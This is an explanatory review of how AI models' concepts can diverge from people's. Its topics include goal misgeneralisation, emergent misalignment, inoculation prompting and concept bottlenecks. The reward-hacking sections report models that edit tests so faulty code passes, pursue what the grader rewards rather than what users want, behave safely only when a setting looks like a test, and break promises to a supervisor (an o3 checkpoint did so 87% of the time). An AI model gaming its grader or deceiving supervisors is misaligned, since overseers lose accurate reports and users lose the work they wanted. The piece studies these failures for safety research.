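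Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for the task of finding the right translation. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. The task gets harder the more the model's ontology differs from a person's. If the predictor has a variable close to "diamond", the translator can be very simple, and a preference for simple reporters may be enough to select it. If the predictor describes the scene very differently, translating could be more complex than imitating a person, in which case the same preference would select the simulator.

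They worry more about messy ontologies, whose variables people might not recognise as abstractions, than about neat mismatches, which they don't think are the most likely kind. An example of a neat mismatch is a system that describes the world in atoms while people describe it in objects.

### When a system replaces its own concepts

A developer could try to avoid translation by stating a goal in the system's own terms, but the system may later adopt a better model of the world that lacks those terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model might not include atoms, leaving the goal undefined.

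De Blanc proposes finding a map from states in the new model to states in the old one, and scoring each new state by the old states it maps to. The best map is the one that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions most accurately.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. The best map his program found was:

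| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal survives because the right-hand end of the new corridor maps to the right-hand end of the old one. It helps that the agent's sensors can detect the ends. If the goal had instead been to stay in the left half of the old corridor, positions 1 and 2, the translated goal would give full value to positions 1 and 2 of the new corridor and about half to position 3, the middle. Whether the middle counts as part of the left half is a question that arises only in the new corridor, and the map gives it partial value without anyone having decided that it should.

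De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal by what the agent's sensors show, since that definition would still apply if the agent's model changed. But the agent might then manipulate its sensors, as in the vault example.

### Can words do the pointing?

Wentworth's and de Blanc's examples involve systems whose models may contain no human concepts. But language models learn from human text and already represent many everyday categories, as well as something close to truth for simple statements. The person who went round the wall could tell a language model "I didn't know that was a gate", so it wouldn't need to infer anything from their walks.

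The researchers who describe these problems accept part of this. Wentworth thinks even an alien could recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to, because examining one tree tells you about others. This is the idea behind natural abstractions. Christiano and colleagues say language models may think mostly in human concepts, but that some of the models' thinking may be quite alien.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how good the match would have to be. They recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and evaluators, watching on video, thought it had grasped the ball. They therefore rewarded hovering. In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator's feedback is:

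feedback = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (how much the evaluator values it)

A learner with access to the evaluators' beliefs can attribute the reward to grasping instead of hovering. Its features can differ from the evaluators' as long as a linear translation can turn its features into theirs in a way that fits their beliefs, and those beliefs cover enough different situations. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to supply the features, but they haven't tested this.

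If their condition is right, the success of linear probes on many human concepts is encouraging. But a model that contains a concept doesn't necessarily pursue it. A capable language model can represent both "the diamond is in the room" and "people will think the diamond is in the room", and something still has to determine which one guides its actions. Better knowledge of people may even make a human simulator easier to build, because a model that understands human concepts well can also predict human mistakes. Training on text makes it much more likely that a model contains the concepts our words refer to, but it does less to ensure that the model learns to pursue the right ones.

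### When do boundary errors matter?

Even when a model has the right concept, the concept's boundary will differ slightly from the one people use. This is often harmless. If a photo app disagrees with its user about 1% of the pictures labelled "animal", the user sees an odd result now and then. The errors become more serious when a system searches for cases that score well on some other measure, and the cases it misjudges score unusually well on that measure.

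Suppose an agent writes advertisements and must not deceive anyone. People would call 1% of the ads it accepts as honest deceptive. Sales vary from ad to ad, and we measure them in standard deviations above the average honest ad. The deceptive ads sell 2 standard deviations better on average, with the same spread. If sales in both groups follow a normal distribution, raising the sales target has this effect:

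| Sales target | Accepted ads that meet it | Deceptive share of these |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 36 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 in 340 | 54% |
| 4 | 1 in 3,900 | 88% |

The agent's concept of deception is the same in every row. If the misjudged ads sold no better than the others, their share would stay at 1% however high the target, and if they sold worse, their share would fall. The overall error rate alone therefore can't show whether a boundary error is dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the agent gains from the cases it misjudges.

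Unlike a prohibition, a goal to produce as much of something as possible fails when the model's concept is too broad. Suppose an agent's concept of "animal" includes toy dogs. If 1% of the "animals" in an ordinary shelter's records are toys, the agent's count of the shelter's animals will be nearly right. But suppose the agent has £10,000 to house as many animals as it can for a year. If a dog costs £500 and a toy costs £5, it can house 20 dogs or 2,000 toys, so it will choose the toys. If its concept had wrongly excluded greyhounds instead, it could still have housed 20 other dogs.

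This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. They write the measure as:

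*M* = *G* + ξ

Suppose a measure is the sum of the true goal *G* and an independent error *ξ*, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Cases that score above a high threshold *m* then have an average true value of about 4/5 of *m*. Raising the threshold still raises this average, even though the measure gets worse at ranking the top cases.

The result changes if huge errors are much more common than equally huge successes. The highest scores then come mostly from error, and with independent errors, selecting harder eventually stops improving results on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so selecting harder drives the average true value towards its minimum. The animal shelter resembles this example because every £500 the agent spends on toys adds 100 to its count and leaves one dog without a home.

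## When training examples fit several concepts, which one does a model learn?

An agent that counts toy dogs as animals may have made no errors in training, because training examples can fit more than one concept, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose the agent's training examples covered 12 kinds of thing, such as dogs, cats, chairs and lamps, all correctly labeled. If it later meets eight new kinds, including toy dogs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into animals and other things, and all 256 fit the training examples.

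Positive examples alone are especially poor at showing how broad a concept is. If every example of a new word is a terrier, the word could mean "terrier", "dog" or "animal". A poodle with the same label rules out "terrier", but only an animal that isn't a dog, such as a cat labelled "no", can rule out "animal". A person might still notice that it would be a coincidence for every example of "animal" to be a dog. If one animal in ten were a dog, five randomly chosen animals would all be dogs only once in 100,000 tries. Ordinary training scores each example separately, so it doesn't penalise a broad concept for this coincidence.

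### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in agents that pursue goals. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end.

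The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal its designers did not intend.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from its having partly learned to seek the coin. After passing the coin, the trained agent also kept moving to the right.

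A few well-chosen examples can largely fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In both experiments, some of the new levels had the coin somewhere other than the end.

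A model can also learn an unintended concept when some training examples contradict it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The researchers expect training to favour unintended goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often on the way to it.

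In another maze the goal was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. If the designers meant "line", the agent learned the color instead of the shape, although both fit the training mazes equally well.

None of this shows that the agents failed to represent coins or lines. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose its moves learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward learned to value a location. Different parts of one agent can therefore learn different concepts of what was rewarded.

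### Insecure code and harmful answers

A language model already represents far more concepts than a game-playing agent, so its training examples can fit lessons that go well beyond their topic. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

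Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational in the conversation. The table compares three lessons a model could draw from the insecure code.

| Possible lesson | Fits insecure code with no explanation? | Fits insecure code for teaching? | Predicts harm on other topics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Yes | Yes | No |
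| Harm the person who asks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Act like a malicious character | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last two lessons, harming the user and playing a malicious character, predict harm on other topics after one kind of training but not the other. The models therefore seem to have learned something broader than the topic of their examples, and the purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. The controls don't show which of the two lessons the models learned, since both make the same predictions here.

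It is also possible that the models lost some of their earlier safety training instead of learning something new. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding this training. The educational control is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which any insecure code erodes the safety training. It could still be that only examples that conflict with the safety training erode it.

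### Why a broad lesson might win

A broad lesson may need a smaller change to the model. Suppose a toy model's tendency to write insecure code is 3*u* + *v*, where *u* is a general tendency towards malice and *v* is a tendency specific to insecure code. Both start at 0, and training has to bring the total to 10. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the total, so *u* grows three times as fast as *v*. Training stops at *u* = 3 and *v* = 1:

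3*u* + *v* = 9 + 1 = 10

Changing *v* alone would have required raising it to 10. If the model's malice on unrelated questions is 3*u*, it is now 9, although no training example required it. The developer could correct this by adding harmless answers to unrelated questions to the training data, because only *u* = 0 and *v* = 10 would then fit all the examples.

The toy model also fits the educational control. A teacher doesn't need malice to write a flawed example, so *u* would no longer help to fit the data, and training would change only *v*. The toy model shows how a model can learn a broad lesson instead of a narrow one without any preference for harm, though it doesn't show that real models work the same way.

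The same breadth can be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction), mixing a small amount of data on these traits into a model's broader training. According to OpenAI, the model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice, even when the added data came from a single domain. The trained models were also harder to steer towards harm.

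These gains show that training on one domain can change behaviour in others, but not what the model learned. A model that had learned "be truthful" would do better on a test of deception, but so would one that had learned "graders like truthful answers", as long as it could tell what a grader would like.

### Changing the lesson by changing the framing

The educational control suggests that changing the reason for bad behaviour can narrow what a model learns from it. Developers would like to narrow what models learn from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by editing the tests so that faulty code passes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on other prompts.

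In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the hack. Hacking then fits the lesson "do what the prompt asks", so training puts less pressure on the model to learn "cheat when you can". Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. They cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on interventions that hide misalignment until a trigger appears in the context. We should expect this, since the new examples also fit "cheat when the prompt looks like this one".

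*Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes a more general label. Developers would tell the model when it is in competitive training on skills, having explained in earlier training what it should learn from it. The model might then learn to pursue its score ruthlessly in that setting without becoming ruthless elsewhere.

### How a trait spreads without being the goal

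Following a hint is a different concept from giving the right answer. Even when it fits only some of the training examples, RL can make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how this happens.

Give each of a model's outputs a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if the answer agrees with a hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let *T* be the average score, and let *ω* be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of *ω* is 1, because probabilities still have to add up to 1. The change in the trait is then:

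Δ*T* = average(*ωs*) − average(*s*) = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the outputs that become more likely tend to have the trait. The full equation has a second term for changes in the score of a given output. This term is zero for a trait of the text itself, but it matters if researchers measure a trait from the model's representations, because training can change the direction that represents the trait.

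Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it agrees with a hint 25% of the time. A training step then makes correct answers twice as likely relative to wrong ones, which gives *ω* = 1.6 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. If the hints are right 90% of the time, agreement with them changes to:

0.25 × (0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.38

Agreement rises by 13 percentage points, even though the reward depends only on correctness. If the hints are right 25% of the time, the same calculation gives 25%, so agreement does not change. If they are right only 10% of the time, agreement falls to 22%.

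Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user suggesting an answer, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The share of hints that were correct varied between training runs, from 10% to 90%. The researchers then tested the models on 512 other questions with wrong hints, and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

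Even in the 50% case, the model learned to follow the hint, a concept that earned the reward on only half the training examples, instead of doing the arithmetic, which would have earned it on all of them. This is probably because such a small model was poor at arithmetic at the start, and following a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options.

The covariance closely matched the measured rise in hint-following. But calculating *ω* requires the model from after the training step, so the equation accounts for a change without predicting which trait will spread. It does show that selection cannot amplify a trait that none of the outputs has. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related effect, in which strategies that a model explores early can get more reinforcement and increase their advantage, so two models with the same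 reward could end up with different solutions.

Developers may not notice a trait spreading this way. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four environments with built-in shortcuts, such as copying text to score better on an automatic metric, or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the model's ordinary score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common.

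### What the grader rewards or what people want

In RL on language models, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they or the users want, but "do what the grader rewards" fits every training example by construction. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, but no training example can reward something the grader doesn't.

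Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, as the CoinRun agent did in training. To find out whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers have to change what it believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. The summary post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also gives CoinRun as an example of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

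The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in Python code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotation marks.

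The documents have to describe two parties in conflict. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to EU law, because it inferred that the leadership must endorse the law. A model that had learned to please only users could likewise treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users prefer.

Højmark and colleagues measure the effect as a gap in log-odds:

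gap = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

Here *R*₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader prefers that behaviour, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. Log-odds make it easier to compare behaviours with different starting rates, because a rate that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 percentage points.

They applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three matters of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew in the grader's favour during training. The gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little.

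Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
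|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke close to 87% of its promises before it saw any documents, and learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, because the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises under both beliefs than it had before seeing them.

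Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points after this training, up from 33 before it. Kimi K2.5's shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the models' ways of cheating, so the models had probably learned more than a habit of editing tests.

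### How specific is "what the grader wants"?

Højmark and colleagues found that none of the alternative explanations they examined could adequately explain why later checkpoints follow the grader more. If the only cause were that later checkpoints absorb or recall the documents better, the other gaps would probably have widened too. It is unclear how far the result extends, because it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

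The test also works less well on a model that follows users. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the test could identify each. It mostly succeeded for the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users showed a slight preference for the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader beforehand.

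The method assumes that the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues argue that "grader", "user" and "developer" are natural abstractions for the model, since each has a distinct role in its situation. They accept that a severe mismatch could turn the measured changes into noise, and that heavy RL could give models concepts that documents can't easily describe.

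A rough match would be consistent with several concepts. The discussion under *Physics of RL* says a model might represent reward as what the grader wants, as whatever will update its weights, or as a number in a particular place in memory. All three coincide in ordinary training, but only a model that represents reward as the number has a direct reason to tamper with the memory. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues similarly that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The contrastive test distinguishes the grader from the user, but not these finer concepts from each other.

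### When does training favour the grader?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make traits more common. The researchers tested it on different RL pipelines and models. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address their root cause.

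*Physics of RL* uses simplified equations to work out when training favours reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely. On each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about the grader or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. Leaving these improvements aside, the dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

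d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − *l*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, *g* is the average reward of those attempts, and *l* is the average reward of the rest. If *g* is larger than *l*, *p* rises, but slowly at first if it starts small. In the post's simulations, training had to be more varied for this reasoning to become dominant when it was rarer at the start.

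To see why variety matters, suppose a developer can afford 10,000 attempts in total. A local trick succeeds at a rate of *k*/(*k* + 100) after *k* attempts in its own environment. Reasoning about the grader is harder to learn but carries over completely, so it succeeds at a rate of *K*/(*K* + 1,000) after *K* attempts anywhere. If the model practised only one of the two, it would reach these success rates:

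| Environments | Attempts in each | Local tricks | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 91% |

The result depends on how well each approach transfers. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. It also treats the two kinds of skill as completely separate, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

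The comparison also leaves out the concept developers want the model to learn. "Do what the user wants" works in many environments too, and a commenter on the post points out that arithmetic generalises well without being reward-seeking. Variety in training is therefore a reason to expect a model to learn broad concepts over narrow ones, but which of two broad concepts it learns depends on the cases in which they earn different rewards.

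Suppose the grader and the user agree on 98% of tasks, and on the other 2% the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. A model that always satisfies the grader earns 100% of the possible reward, and one that always satisfies the user earns 98%. Under the replicator equation, the time for grader-following to grow from 1% of attempts to 50% is:

*t* = ln(99)/0.02 ≈ 230

If the grader were wrong on only 0.2% of tasks, this would take ten times as long. With a perfect grader, both concepts would earn the same reward and the share would stay at 1%. In this model, a better grader slows the shift away from what users want but never reverses it. A penalty for thinking about the grader could reverse it, for example if training penalised long reasoning. If that penalty were 1% of the reward, following the user would earn more whenever the grader was wrong on fewer than 1% of tasks.

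## What can overseers do when a model's concepts differ from theirs?

A model that has learned to satisfy its grader instead of its users can score well throughout training, so an overseer can't detect the difference from its scores. The overseer can search the model's mistakes for signs of this difference, restrict the model to human concepts, learn the model's concepts, or translate its internal activity into words. Each approach has had some success with typical cases, but all have difficulty with borderline ones.

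### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

A self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still brake, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky may not. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, developed a way to tell such mistakes apart. They take the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, place them at the bottom of a human hierarchy, and add them up level by level. The probability of "tree" is then the sum of the probabilities of maple, oak and every other tree. At each level they measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

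*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If the model is unsure only between kinds of tree, its uncertainty disappears at the level of "tree". Suppose it divides its probability 60/20/20 on three pictures:

| Classes considered | Broader categories | Entropy over classes | Entropy over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple 60%, oak 20%, pine 20% | Trees 100% | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |
| Shark 60%, whale 20%, dolphin 20% | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits |
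| Elephant 60%, mushroom 20%, cup 20% | Three unrelated categories | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |

The method's main measure, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy from one level of the hierarchy to the next. A second measure, concept co-confusion, finds pairs of concepts that the model often splits its probability between. A 60/40 split scores 0.97 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. The third measure, subgraph preference, counts how often the model's most probable answer in one part of the hierarchy is more probable than its top answer in another part.

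In a case study, Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. It was confident of a single class or group in nearly half of its decisions, which included only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, its uncertainty spanned at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its errors were therefore not harmless confusions between similar classes. It did much better on people, where grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women together as "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty between them.

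These percentages need a baseline, because merging classes can never increase entropy. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes would have an entropy of 6.64 bits over the classes and 4.32 bits over the groups, a drop of 35%.

A poor match can also result from problems with the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 has two groups of vehicles only because every group must have five members, and the classifier's confusions didn't follow that division. It also puts sharks and whales in different groups for biological reasons that are hardly visible in a tiny photograph. Boggust and colleagues showed four medical coding experts how a collection of hospital records used disease codes. The experts found departures from the World Health Organization's standards and also recognised known problems in the standards themselves.

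The method can show which level of detail a model favours, but the result depends on which words the test includes. For the prompt "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in", an existing benchmark compares only "Alberta" with "Canada". On such questions about places, BERT-large gave the specific answer a higher probability 42% of the time. When Boggust and colleagues compared the specific answer and everything below it in the hierarchy with everything above it, the figure was 97%. Some of this increase may come from the number of words on each side, since the highest of many probabilities tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

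The main objection is that the method detects a difference only where the model is uncertain. If a classifier is certain that a toy dog is an animal, its entropy is 0 at every level, so there is no confusion to analyse. Overseers most need to find confident errors about a concept's boundary, but finding this one requires a correctly labelled picture of a toy dog.

### Restricting a model to human concepts

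A concept bottleneck model is meant to reduce the need for such searches by limiting the model to concepts that people have listed. Its first stage scores an input on each concept, such as "striped breast" or "hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird. Its second stage predicts the species from these scores alone. An overseer can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the prediction changes. AligNet moves a model's concepts closer to people's but doesn't prevent the model from using anything else it represents.

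In practice, the scores often carry more than the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict whether someone is male and hides the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Suppose the scores are:

| | Men's team | Women's team |
|---|---|---|
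| Young | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Older | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score classifies everyone's age correctly. If both teams have the same mix of ages, the score also gives one full bit of information about a person's sex, although their true age gives none. An overseer who sees only that "young" affects the prediction would conclude that the model predicts sex from age. Correcting the score for age could then introduce an error about sex. If the overseer changes a man's score from 0.9 to 0.1 because he is older than the model estimated, the second stage will classify him as a member of the women's team.

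Leakage doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. Overseers can look for it by giving the second stage only the scores for concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. If the second stage still predicts well, those scores must contain extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends this test by adding the concepts back in order of relevance and measuring, as each is added, how much better the second stage predicts from the model's scores than from the true concept values.

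*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two measures of leakage. The first is how much more information about the answer a concept's predicted score contains than its true value does. The second is how much more information the predicted scores of two concepts contain about each other than their true values do.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
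|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based version predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which defeats the purpose of a bottleneck. Its concept scores show little leakage because the prediction doesn't depend on them. The concept embedding model leaks about twice as much as the standard design. It represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such richer representations tend to increase leakage. The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences between them mean little.

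Leakage estimates also depend on the classifier used to make them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tried several classifiers and found that some gave more stable estimates than others. They tested mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked.

A simple remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. The basketball model's 0.9 and 0.8 would both become "yes", which would remove the information about the team. The model could still encode the team by giving some wrong answers about age, but an overseer could see the drop in its accuracy on age.

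Concept bottlenecks work less well when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two species of bird have the same listed attributes, a strict yes-or-no bottleneck can't tell them apart, and a looser one can do so only by leaking extra information. Some designs therefore give the second stage a direct route to other information about the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such routes as another source of leakage. A list for bird species might be nearly complete, but a list for an agent that answers questions and writes software would have to cover almost everything people ask about.

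Even without leakage, a bottleneck guarantees only that the model's decisions pass through features that fit the training labels. If every striped breast in the training photographs is also brown, the feature labelled "striped breast" could represent "brown" instead. For a concept like "deceptive", any disagreement among the people who labelled the examples also affects what the bottleneck learns.

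### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Restricting a model to human concepts is a poor choice when its own are better. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

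AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in its representations that satisfied this condition at every step:

*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the representation of a position in the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ is the representation of the matching position in a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

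Most of the resulting candidates were of no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each one on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the relevant positions. They trained the student on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept's direction better than patterns from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Only about 1.7% of the candidates passed both tests:

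0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017

There is some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In one late layer of its network, the representations of 17,184 positions from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The positions themselves were no more varied, spanning 728 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. But the number of dimensions is only a rough guide to the number of concepts, and an extra dimension may not be useful.

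The grandmasters first tried to solve positions based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, then tried again. All four improved. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the side of the board where the attack is. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move instead and regroups its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero is freer to combine them.

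With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The student network experiment is more informative, because training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the student less than training on examples of a concept.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to teach people a model's concepts. The best players in the world were available as students, and they can use a strong program to check that a strange move works. An overseer who learned a model's unfamiliar concept of "harm" would have no similar way to check whether it was better than the human one or merely different. The examples came from positions that illustrate a concept well, so they teach typical cases better than borderline ones. A grandmaster who has seen a quiet regrouping beat an attack several times still has to learn when the attack would have been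 better.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts without names for them, but overseers need a word for a concept to write rules or reports about it. An existing word can mislead. For example, VGG-16's "animal" dimension was high for cages and low for some animals, but anyone who reads that it represents animals will assume it excludes cages.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words. A new word could name a machine concept that people need to learn or a precise human concept that they want to teach a machine. They recommend an intermediate level of detail, because a word for one unusual photograph would rarely be useful again and a word as broad as "thing" would convey almost nothing.

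Overseers can teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only that word's vector on examples. Users can then put the word in ordinary instructions. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied.

Both words stand for things people already understand, so they show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine, but they are much weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concept the same way. With a new word for "animals and cages", readers would at least know not to assume the usual boundary, but they would still have to learn the new boundary from examples. The approach could also become unmanageable if a model has thousands of concepts that need names.

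### Translating internal activity into text

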